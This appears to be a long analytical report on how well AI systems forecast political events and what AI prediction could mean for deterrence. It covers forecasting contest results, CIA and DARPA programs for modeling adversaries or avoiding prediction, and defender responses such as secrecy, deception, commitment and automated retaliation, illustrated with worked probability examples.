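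A good intelligence service can look unreliable if its warnings lead attackers to give up. If a service detects ten real plans for an attack and warns of all ten, and four attackers give up as a result, only six attacks happen. The service then appears to have been right 60 percent of the time, the same record as a service that raised four false alarms in ten warnings. Nobody outside the Kremlin can be sure whether the Americans were wrong about 16 February 2022 or whether Putin changed the date because they had discovered it.

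A challenger that uses forecasts to decide when to attack also cannot check all of them. In the worked example, it attacks only after a forecast of "yield", so it learns whether those forecasts were right. After a forecast of "fight", it does not attack and never learns what the defender would have done. With an even chance of opposition, half of its forecasts would go untested, and it could not tell a system that correctly identified resolved defenders from one that mistook every bluff for resolve.

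## How well AI systems forecast political events

Public forecasting contests avoid some of the problems with judging intelligence services, because entrants state their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome and organizers count failures as well as successes. By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems in these contests were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But few of the questions resembled the one a challenger needs answered, which is whether a particular leader would fight if attacked.

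### What the scores measure

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, on which lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster whose 80 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time averages 0.16 on them.

Whether 0.16 is a good score depends on the questions. If only one event in ten happens, a person who answers "10 percent" every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62 percent of the variation in performance.

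Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested language models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and prices serve as the crowd's probability estimates. The models saw only the question, with no news or market price. On questions settled after mid-2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216. The models were older and had no web search, so current systems should do better.

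### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts in scored tournaments have been exceptionally accurate. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as stock prices and interest rates. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often concern one-off events.

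The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. The latest AI systems answered none of the same questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how far the market price was from the outcome.

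In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

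"Indistinguishable" means the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15 percent. A test like this can miss a real difference if there are too few questions. The institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasters becomes less reliable over time.

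### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the claim. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the institute had compared constantly improving software with a two-year-old sample of human work. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, with little chance to update their answers, although experiments show that they do better in teams. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure, while even its basic client jobs use at least 16.

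The company also thought many of the questions were unsuitable. One market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas the company's clients bring new and poorly documented problems.

The most important concern for deterrence is that AI systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent price for each market question. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. An AI system forecasting for a government that is planning a surprise attack would have no market price to copy, because nobody is betting on how the rival would respond to a plan they have not heard of.

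In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested this objection on more than 420,000 forecasts, using ForecastBench's index, on which always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the displayed price would score about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying cannot fully explain either result. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

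Most systems did much worse. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. ForecastBench also runs simple models that lack the top entrants' tools. These typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50 percent. The best systems can search for news, so they probably depend less on the price. Murphy's system did better overall than three leading entrants on a set of 400 past questions, but even it was not significantly more accurate than the market on the market questions.

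The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the round unless its design changes.

### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving the same questions to automated forecasting programs, or bots, and to ten professional forecasters during the same season. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus then compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. On its scale, zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

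| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result is consistent with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported an even smaller gap for the summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The best individual forecasters are still human, but their lead is shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

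In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead over bots at Metaculus as evidence against parity. That argument is now out of date, because Metaculus published its spring result in September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

Some former doubters have changed their minds. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and he noted in August that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first. ForecastBench and Metaculus use different questions, people and scoring rules, so their agreement is good evidence that AI has roughly matched top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

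### Predicting what a government will choose

Typical Metaculus questions were about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Some contests include questions about war, such as whether the United States would attack Iran. But Metaculus breaks down its results by answer type, such as yes/no or numeric, and ForecastBench by the question's source, so neither breakdown shows how well AI predicts a government's decision to fight.

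Studies disagree about whether language models forecast politics better than economics. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that every model it tested did better on politics. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026. They chose 11 moments in its first days, such as Iran's retaliation and the naming of a new supreme leader, gave the models only the news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political signals and interactions among several governments, though some did expect escalation before the fighting began.

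The two studies may disagree because "politics" covers very different kinds of events. Election forecasters have polls and a fixed date to work with, which they lack when predicting what a government under attack will do. The samples are also small. Li, Li and Cong had only 34 geopolitical questions from after mid-2025, on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored an excellent 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 a poor 0.229. Five or six confident mistakes would account for the difference.

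The *Financial Times* ran a test that is closer to predicting a leader's choice, since it concerned decisions by a small group of officials. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared forecasts from an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its written explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting they were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties and the AI's estimate was at one point below 90 percent. However, the Federal Reserve is easy to predict because it meets on a published schedule and usually tries not to surprise anyone, whereas a leader who relies on strategic ambiguity wants to be hard to predict.

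A challenger also needs a conditional forecast of whether its adversary would fight if attacked. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected AI to improve gradually on these questions. They would not guess whether it was yet better than the average smart person, but thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. They also expected better measurements in a few months.

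Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because attackers choose when to attack based partly on what they know about the defender. Suppose an American president is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to defend Taiwan, and Beijing sometimes finds out which. It attacks in 40 percent of the cases where the president is unwilling and 10 percent of those where he is willing. The correct forecast for "If China attacks, will the United States intervene?" is then 20 percent. But if Beijing had learned nothing about the president and attacked because of that forecast, the chance of intervention would be 50 percent.

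Beijing needs to predict what its own attack would cause, but nobody can rerun history to check such a prediction. Alexander describes an attempt to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This may show how much worse AI is at causal questions than at ordinary forecasting questions, but only within the game.

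### Sparse data and unpredictable people

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) examined AI forecasting from the perspective of intelligence services in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a study for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found no AI system that could consistently predict geopolitical crises. They named a shortage of data and the difficulty of modeling individuals' decisions as the main obstacles.

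Wars and coups are rare, and researchers have recorded them inconsistently. Most datasets contain a few dozen cases, or hundreds at best, but a good model might need tens of thousands. Weather forecasters have an easier task because even a cyclone is an extension of an ordinary storm, and they have plenty of data on storms.

Since 2025, language models have partly overcome the shortage of data on past wars. They do not need a large dataset of wars because they can assess a new dispute from a written description, using information about history and politics from their training, much as an analyst would. Their results on one-off events suggest that they can match skilled people despite sparse conflict data. However, the small number of cases still seriously limits how well anyone can test their predictions of decisions to go to war.

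Individuals still seem hard to model. Leaders may act on impulse, seize an unexpected opportunity or deceive the people around them, and Balakrishnan and colleagues noted that even good secret intelligence often fails to reveal what they intend. Someone no agency is watching can also start a crisis, like the Tunisian fruit seller whose suicide set off the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan and colleagues accepted that "digital twins", or simulated copies of leaders, might come very close to the leaders' thinking, but the contest results since then do not test that possibility. They expected AI to be more useful for tracking the conditions that make a war likely than for predicting when it will start.

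The same study mentions that Rhombus Power, an American company, used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The study cites a 2024 Associated Press story but does not give the dates or probabilities of the forecasts or the company's record on other crises. Without those details, the example is weak evidence. If a good system is right about such events 90 percent of the time and a useless one 50 percent, then someone who first thought a system equally likely to be good or useless should put the chance that it is good at only 64 percent after one correct forecast. That figure is too high if companies publicize their successes but not their failures.

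It would be especially useful to know what the software predicted in April 2021, when Russia also massed troops on the border but did not invade. A system that treated every large buildup as the start of a war would have been right in 2022 and wrong the year before. The forecast also concerned an attacker whose preparations satellites could see, whereas a defender's willingness to fight may not be observable before the attack.

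### Whether there is a ceiling

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander quotes their argument at length in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They think computers are far better than people at chess because human limitations matter a great deal in that game, whereas much of the error in political forecasting comes from chance, which greater intelligence can't remove. They believe skilled forecasters are already close to the lowest error anyone could achieve, and that AI is especially unlikely to do much better than teams of people using simple software.

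Alexander disagrees with them in general but admits that he has found no decisive refutation. He argues against a ceiling mainly from the trend: AI models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus, and if that continued, they would be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027. The results so far fit both views. The bot team went from 20 points behind the professionals to almost level, as steady progress would predict. It then hardly moved between spring and summer, which could be a sign of a ceiling, but one season is too short to tell.

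The limit on forecasting accuracy also depends on what information the forecaster has. If a leader has secretly made a decision, the outcome is uncertain to people who read the news but not to the leader's closest adviser. A system with access to intercepted messages could then do much better than any panel of superforecasters without them. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is much stronger when the leader has not yet decided, or when an accident could start a war.

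AI could change how governments plan even if it never becomes more accurate than people. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A challenger could ask about hundreds of versions of an attack and choose the one with the lowest predicted chance of a response. But if every forecast contains some error, the version that looks safest will often be one whose risk the system has underestimated.

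### From an average to a single leader

A contest score is an average over many questions, and many of them are easy. Dominus found that for about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market's probability was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Good results on these questions can hide bad results on the few questions that matter most.

A system's forecasts can be perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about crises. Suppose it gives 100 forecasts of 80 percent, and 80 of the events happen. Ninety of the forecasts might be about routine matters, of which 76 came true, and the other ten about leaders in a crisis, of which only four did. A challenger who read "80 percent likely to yield" would think the forecast accurate enough to cancel the deterrent effect of an even-odds threat like the one in the worked example, even though six of the ten crisis forecasts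 were wrong.

Consulting several AI systems may not improve a forecast much. Li, Li and Cong found that models tended to make large errors on the same questions, especially about events after their training data ended, and that the Claude models in particular gave similar, hedged answers. A secretive leader may also be trying to mislead observers, a problem that rarely arises when forecasting car deliveries or the weather.

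Forecasters are known to do poorly on unprecedented events, even when no one is trying to deceive them. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence, but he writes that they have underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters who do very well on ordinary questions can therefore be wrong in the same direction for years about something new.

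A government also cannot simply test its system on old crises. A language model's training data includes how the Cuban missile crisis ended, so a correct "prediction" of it may be only recall. Li, Li and Zhou cite research showing that telling a model to ignore its training data does not solve this problem, so they chose a war that began after the models were trained. A government would have to wait for new crises, and most leaders face very few.

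## American programs to predict adversaries and to avoid being predicted

A government in a crisis needs to predict a few particular people, whereas forecasting contests cover many kinds of events. The CIA and the US military have worked on software that models foreign leaders or other adversaries. The military now also wants software that makes its own commanders harder to predict. Outsiders know much more about the aims of these programs than about how well they work.

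### Simulated leaders at the CIA

By January 2025 the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. CIA analysts profile leaders using spies' reports and public information to help predict what those leaders will do, and the chatbot now helps with that work. It presumably draws on the same material, though the CIA has not said exactly what goes into it. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said new tools had also helped analysts process secretly acquired information. If the chatbot can use such information, it has an advantage over every system in the public contests.

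An analyst might ask a virtual leader how he would react to new sanctions and why, and discover a reaction that nobody had considered. That would be useful even if the tool could not estimate how likely the reaction was. But a government deciding whether to risk a war also needs the probability, and the CIA has published no figures on how often the virtual leaders' answers match what the real leaders do. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, praised the tool as an app deployed in a "cheaper, faster fashion", but that describes how the agency built it and doesn't show how well it forecasts.

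The CIA could test the tool by recording its answers before anyone knows the outcome, as Feder said the agency had done with Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model. Kent's story about the imitation Kremlin staff, whose answers he thought Khrushchev would have ignored, is a good reason to insist on such a test.

Asking the virtual leader the same question many times does not test whether it matches the real one. Suppose analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that a rival leader is cautious and a 40 percent chance that he is reckless, and they build the virtual leader from the cautious profile. They ask it 100 times whether it would fight for an island, and it backs down 97 times. If a cautious leader would fight 3 percent of the time and a reckless one 80 percent of the time, the chance that the real leader would fight is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.8, or about 34 percent. Repeating the question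 cannot reveal the analysts' doubt about the profile, because that doubt does not affect the virtual leader's answers. A challenger with the 4 percent threshold from the nuclear version of the worked example would attack if it accepted the 3 percent figure.

### From COMPASS to Kallisti

In 2018, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, sought bids for a program called COMPASS. The program focused on the "gray zone" between ordinary competition and war, where a state may hide both who is acting and what they want. Heather Roff (2018) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that DARPA wanted one decision aid to work out an adversary's goals and strategy, and another to estimate who was taking part in its campaign, when they would act, and which steps depended on others. A single interface would show commanders the results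 and recommend "probing actions".

A commander takes a probing action to see how the adversary responds. Suppose fishing boats gather near a disputed reef, and there is an even chance that their crews plan to seize it. The commander sends a patrol ship toward them. If crews who plan a seizure stay 80 percent of the time and ordinary fishermen stay 20 percent of the time, there is an 80 percent chance that crews who stay are planning a seizure. But the probe can change the behavior it is supposed to reveal. If the patrol ship angers the ordinary fishermen and half of them stay as a result, that chance is only about 62 percent. A commander who overlooked this effect would be overconfident, as Moscow would be in the RYAN example if it ignored the effect of its own orders.

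Roff thought COMPASS was promising but doubted that it could work. DARPA wanted researchers to assume that adversaries were rational and to leave out theories about "human judgment, irrationality, biases" and limited mental abilities. Software built on that assumption could easily repeat the mistake of Kent's analysts, who could not believe that Khrushchev would misjudge the American reaction.

She also warned that the calculations might be too large for any computer. If ten groups each have five options, there are nearly 10 million combinations after one round of moves and more than 900 billion billion after three. Software can handle this only by simplifying the problem, which may make its advice too crude to use. DARPA expected people to resolve some of the remaining ambiguity, but Roff pointed out that this would be difficult if they could not see how the software had produced its advice.

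In December 2024, DARPA announced plans for a more ambitious program to help leaders deter adversaries or offer them incentives "while preventing unwanted escalation". Its notice to researchers was titled *Theory of Mind*, the psychological term for the ability to infer what other people believe and want. The program became Kallisti, and DARPA asked for proposals in February 2025.

According to DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025), the software would model an adversary's beliefs about its situation, the risks and rewards it sees, and its strategy. People and algorithms would then explore possible courses of action together in a simulation. DARPA originally listed the purpose as "enabling deterrence and compellence" (compellence means using threats to make a rival change what it is already doing). A revised notice three weeks later dropped that phrase but left the rest of the description unchanged.

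The December notice also asked for a way to break a strategy into components and track how it changes. For example, a rival's behavior might at first look like 80 percent patient harassment and 20 percent preparation for a sudden attack, and a shift to 60 and 40 would be a warning. Tracking such shifts would address a weakness in ordinary forecasting. American analysts in 1962 thought missiles in Cuba unlikely partly because putting them there would have broken with past Soviet practice. But the software would need some evidence of the change, and those analysts had almost none.

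DARPA planned for Kallisti to last 30 months, in stages of 12, 6 and 12 months. Research teams would have to meet the goals of each stage before starting the next. Keller (2025) reported in *Wanted* that DARPA expected to award several contracts. A July 2025 copy of the listing for DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025) gave no award date. It is unclear whether DARPA has awarded contracts since, and there are no known results. Even if work had begun when proposals were due, in April 2025, it would continue until October 2027.

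Unlike COMPASS, Kallisti covers irrationality and cultural differences, which it explores with simulated data, according to Sweetspot, a service that summarizes government contract notices. Researchers know exactly what a simulated adversary believes, so they can check whether the software has inferred it. But they also decided how that adversary would behave, so software that infers its beliefs correctly might still fail with a real leader who behaves in ways they did not imagine. Similarly, VRYAN's designers could not check their thresholds against real attacks.

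### How prediction could help a defender

In the worked example, a challenger attacks if it thinks the chance of opposition is below a threshold that depends on its gains and losses. Kallisti would try to estimate both the challenger's belief and its threshold. Both matter because a defender might see the same preparations for attack from a challenger that thinks opposition is unlikely and from one that is willing to attack even if opposition is likely.

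In the first case, the challenger has the usual threshold of 0.4 but thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that the defender will fight. A resolved defender could prevent the attack by sending troops, or by some other signal that raised this estimate above 40 percent. In the second, the challenger already sees a 50 percent chance of opposition but wants the island so much that an unopposed conquest would be worth 140 instead of 40, which raises its threshold to 140/200, or 0.7. The defender would have to raise the estimate above 70 percent or, if it stayed at 50 percent, increase the challenger's loss from a war from 60 to more than 140. Without a good estimate of what the challenger believes and wants, the defender may choose the wrong remedy.

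Better prediction could also help a defender avoid making unnecessary threats. If the challenger already sees a 50 percent chance of opposition, and any chance above 40 percent is enough to deter it, it will not attack, and moving more troops to the island might only frighten it.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan also expects more accurate predictions of adversaries' behavior to help deterrence, which often fails because of misperception and incomplete information. She adds that this benefit depends on reliable algorithms and data without too much bias. Her argument is strongest when a defender is predicting a challenger, or when a challenger wrongly expects a resolved defender to yield. It does not cover the bluffing defender in the worked example, whose threat works only because the challenger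 is poorly informed.

Lonergan also thinks there is a great deal of hype about how AI will transform deterrence. She expects no "uniform effect" because military AI includes intelligence software, drones and tools for cyberattacks, and each could affect deterrence differently. This doesn't rule out a large effect from one particular use, such as predicting a leader's resolve.

A forecast of attack can also make a crisis more dangerous by giving the defender a reason to strike first, as in Schelling's burglar game. The notice for Kallisti's predecessor mentions avoiding escalation as a goal, but to meet it, the software would need to predict both what the adversary wants to do and how it would interpret American actions.

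### What systems in the field do

Maven, the best-known military AI system already in use, has a different purpose. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone video using software. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version, the Maven Smart System, was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). During exercises, NATO headquarters used Maven to get a clearer picture of where forces were and what they were doing, and to help commanders make decisions. About 550 people used it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre.

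Maven could supply evidence for forecasting whether a foreign leader would go to war, although such forecasting is not among these announced uses. If software detects that an army has moved fuel and field hospitals toward a border, that information can help an analyst judge whether the army's government intends to invade. Before the invasion of Ukraine, however, analysts found it much easier to see the troops than to determine what Putin intended.

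The American defense department's priorities for military AI include planning, intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Predicting foreign leaders' decisions could be part of intelligence, but most of the list concerns running a military campaign. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who argue that AI will help armed forces most with organization, planning and logistics and will not replace human judgment in war. Maven is consistent with their view but is weak evidence for it, because militaries may keep their forecasts of foreign leaders secret.

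The CIA's chatbot is the only publicly described American system that is both in use and meant to help predict foreign leaders. A rival worried that the United States will predict its decisions therefore has little reason to fear Maven, except as a source of evidence.

### Tactics that rivals cannot predict

In May 2026 DARPA asked for proposals for a program that would protect American commanders from prediction. *DISCORD* describes a "tactics engine" that would combine live sensor data with detailed simulations to continually generate new options. It would offer several good but very different plans instead of looking for a single best one. Commanders could then use their own judgment in ways that adversaries cannot "poison, stymie, or accurately predict".

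One reason to want several plans is that an adversary with similar software could also calculate the best one. For example, suppose a defender has two equally valuable sites and can guard only one each night. An attacker chooses a site and succeeds if it is unguarded. If the attacker can predict the guarded site 70 percent of the time from the defender's habits, it goes to the other site and succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the defender decides by tossing a fair coin and keeps the result secret, the attacker succeeds only 50 percent of the time, however much it has learned about the defender's past choices.

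The coin may be enough to deter the attack, even though the attacker knows exactly how the defender chooses. As in the earlier example, suppose the attacker gains 40 from a success and loses 60 from a failure. With a 70 percent chance of success, an attack is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60, or 10, so the attacker goes ahead. With a 50 percent chance, it is worth −10, so the attacker does not attack.

The defender need not guard both sites equally often. If a successful attack gains the attacker 3 at the first site and 1 at the second, and a failed attack loses nothing, a defender who chooses by tossing a fair coin lets the attacker gain 1.5 on average by attacking the first site. The defender does better by guarding the first site three-quarters of the time. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average at either site, so it gains nothing from predicting that the defender will usually guard the first.

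Randomizing protects a defender from an adversary who studies its habits, but not from one who can observe its current movements. Suppose the defender flips a coin to decide which of two sites to guard. If the attacker's drone correctly identifies the guarded site 90 percent of the time, the attacker can strike the other site and succeed 90 percent of the time. The defender must still hide the guards or move them too late for the attacker to react.

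DISCORD also leaves the final choice to a commander, who may have habits too. If the software suggests guarding either site but the commander picks the familiar one 70 percent of the time, the attacker is no worse off than before. DARPA expects commanders' experience and training to make them hard to predict, but officers with the same training may make similar choices. Using a secret random number to choose would be more reliably unpredictable, at least when the plans are about equally good.

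Eric Davis manages DISCORD and, according to the Deccan Herald, led the project that became Kallisti. In a talk reported by ClearanceJobs, he said that current language models lack information about the individual people they support and that "you can't pretrain relationships". He meant American teammates, who can correct the software every day. A foreign leader would be harder to learn about because he has good reason not to help.

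DARPA (2026) wanted DISCORD's software to explain its suggestions so that commanders could check them. It planned the program as two 12-month phases, and Sweetspot reports that the program will end with an exercise against new adversary tactics. Proposals were due in July 2026, so the exercise is unlikely before mid-2028.

### Why a leader cannot toss a coin over war

A president who announced that a coin toss would decide whether to defend the island might not defeat AI forecasts in the same way, because he could ignore the result. Suppose his country would lose 50 by yielding and 80 by fighting. If the challenger attacked and the coin came up "fight", obeying it would increase the country's loss by 30, so he would prefer to yield. A challenger who knew his preferences would expect him to yield whichever way the coin fell.

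The officer guarding the two equally valuable sites is not tempted to overrule the coin, because if the attacker cannot predict where the guards will be, they are as likely to stop an attack at one site as at the other. He also makes the same choice every night, so an adversary that watches for several months can see that the old pattern has disappeared. A president makes decisions about war too rarely for an adversary to check them in the same way.

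A president would also find it hard to explain to the country that its soldiers had died because of a decision made at random, though an officer who placed guards at random could explain that any regular pattern would have helped the enemy.

Schelling's roulette box avoids this problem only because its owner cannot stop the wheel. A president can always ignore the result of a coin toss, so random tactics do little to hide a leader's decision about war. They could indirectly make that decision harder to predict by making the challenger less sure whether the defender could win.

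Varying tactics can also make a first strike harder to distinguish from ordinary activity. If American ships and aircraft stopped having a peacetime routine, a warning system like RYAN would either raise more false alarms or stop flagging unusual movements, including those before a real attack. A defender could reduce this danger by varying how it protects its forces while keeping the peacetime movements of its nuclear bombers and submarines predictable.

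### Secrecy and false evidence

If a government cannot randomize its decision, it can try to hide the evidence that forecasts depend on. In the worked example with an even chance of opposition, a challenger whose forecast has an accuracy of 0.8 attacks four out of five bluffers. If secrecy lowers the accuracy below 0.6, the challenger ignores the forecast and attacks nobody.

Secrecy has the opposite effect on a challenger who already doubts the threat. If the chance that the defender will oppose the challenger is 30 percent, reducing the forecast's accuracy from 80 percent to below about 60 percent would raise the chance of war from 6 to 30 percent, because the challenger would go ahead whatever the forecast. A resolved defender facing such a challenger should want the rival's software to predict its decision correctly.

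Some resolved defenders might therefore show rivals their preparations, which would expose the bluffers. Suppose there are 50 resolved defenders and 50 bluffers, and 17 of the resolved ones reveal convincing evidence that they would fight. Of the 83 that stay silent, only 33 would fight. That is just under 40 percent, which is below the challenger's threshold, so it attacks the silent ones even without a forecast. Secrecy protects bluffers only as long as most resolved defenders are secretive too. Good prediction makes that secrecy harder to sustain, because at an accuracy of 0.8 the challenger mistakenly attacks one in five resolved defenders, which gives them a reason to reveal their preparations.

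Secrecy about a leader's intentions may also lead officials to prepare for the wrong war and allies to doubt that help is coming.

A bluffer can go further and plant evidence that it would fight, for example by leaking false orders or calling up reservists. Suppose this makes the system classify 60 percent of bluffers as fighters instead of 20 percent. Deception would then halve the share of bluffers the challenger attacks, from 80 percent to 40 percent, without changing how often it attacks resolved defenders.

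But convincing evidence is expensive to fake. A bluffer who knows that a rival's software checks for blood supplies, as analysts did before Russia invaded Ukraine, could move blood too, but would then have to pay for more of the preparations for a real war.

False evidence of resolve can also look like preparation for a first strike. Suppose a defender mobilizes only to protect an island, but its rival already thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the defender is about to attack it. If such a mobilization is five times as likely before an attack as at other times, the rival's estimate rises to about 56 percent. That is above the critical risk of one half in the burglar game, so the rival strikes first. In August 2026 an American Special Operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception made a large conflict more likely (Tucker 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises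 chances of large conflict*).

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects AI-enabled deception to be stabilizing. Many analysts fear that AI will make it easier to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. In Lonergan's summary, Geist argues that AI may also make military deception more effective and become a "fog of war machine", which would allow nuclear deterrence to survive.

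For example, suppose a country hides 10 real missile launchers among 90 decoys. An attacker's software identifies 9 of the launchers but also mistakes 9 decoys for real ones. At one warhead per target, the attacker needs 18 warheads to destroy the 9 launchers. If the defender uses AI to design better decoys, and the software still finds the same 9 launchers but now mistakes 45 decoys for real ones, the attacker needs 54 warheads, three times as many. In both cases, one launcher survives to retaliate.

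Geist's argument concerns hiding weapons, and it does not transfer easily to hiding intentions. Decoys can strengthen second-strike capability even if the attacker knows they exist, because the attacker still cannot tell which launchers are real. But once a rival learns that evidence of resolve is often fake, it discounts honest evidence too, so a resolved defender may be unable to prove that it would fight. Deception about resolve may therefore lead to wrong guesses that start wars. It is also uncertain whether decoys will improve faster than the software used to detect them.

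### Commitment and automation

A defender can also respond to prediction by ensuring that it would carry out its threat. The president in the earlier example would lose 50 by yielding and 80 by fighting. Without forecasts, the challenger cannot distinguish him from a resolved leader and never attacks, so he loses nothing by bluffing. With forecasts that are 80 percent accurate, the challenger attacks him four times out of five, and he loses an average of 40.

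Suppose he publicly promises to fight and would lose another 35 in credibility by breaking that promise. He would then lose 85 by yielding, so he would fight. The promise is worth making if it reduces the chance of an attack below one half, since his average loss would then be less than 0.5 × 80, or 40. Better prediction by rivals therefore gives bluffers a reason to replace ambiguity with commitment.

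To get this protection, the president must accept that he may have to fight a war he would rather avoid. He would be deliberately entering what Sagan called the commitment trap. He would also give his ally more freedom to provoke the challenger, and he could not easily retreat if he learned during the crisis that the war would be worse than he thought. A promise that few people notice, or that he could break with little consequence, would not change his choice, and a good forecast would still show that he is likely to yield.

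A more drastic response is to take the decision away from the leader. If a local commander or a machine can retaliate without the president's approval, a challenger who can predict the president perfectly still can't be sure what will happen. This can make a threat more believable, because nobody has to choose a ruinous war after an attack.

Delegation also forces the challenger to predict people it may know very little about. If an attack would affect five local commanders, each with an independent 10 percent chance of using nuclear weapons, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 percent. But those commanders could also make a mistake when nobody has attacked, as the Iraqi missile unit might have done after the explosion near Basra.

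Automatic retaliation removes the risk that a commander will panic, but a false alarm could still trigger it. If a system had a 1 percent chance each year of mistakenly starting a war, the chance of at least one such war in 20 years would be about 18 percent. Having an officer check each alarm would reduce the risk, unless automation bias led the officer to approve every one. It would also mean that the challenger could again try to predict a person's decision.

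Lonergan identifies two further problems. An automatic threat deters only if the rival knows about it and believes it. But governments have reasons to keep such systems secret, and even engineers may struggle to explain what AI software will do. A government that revealed enough to convince a rival might also show that rival how to avoid triggering the system. A rival that obtained a copy of the software could test thousands of possible attacks and choose one just below the threshold for a response.

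The second problem is reassurance. To be deterred, a challenger must believe that it will be safe if it holds back. If it suspects that a machine might attack anyway, or that nobody could stop the machine once it had started, it has less reason to comply. Lonergan makes the same point about speed. A challenger would gain nothing by stopping its invasion after an hour if the defender's software had already launched a full retaliation, or if the challenger could not tell whether the defender could call the retaliation off.

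## Crisis games played with and by AI models

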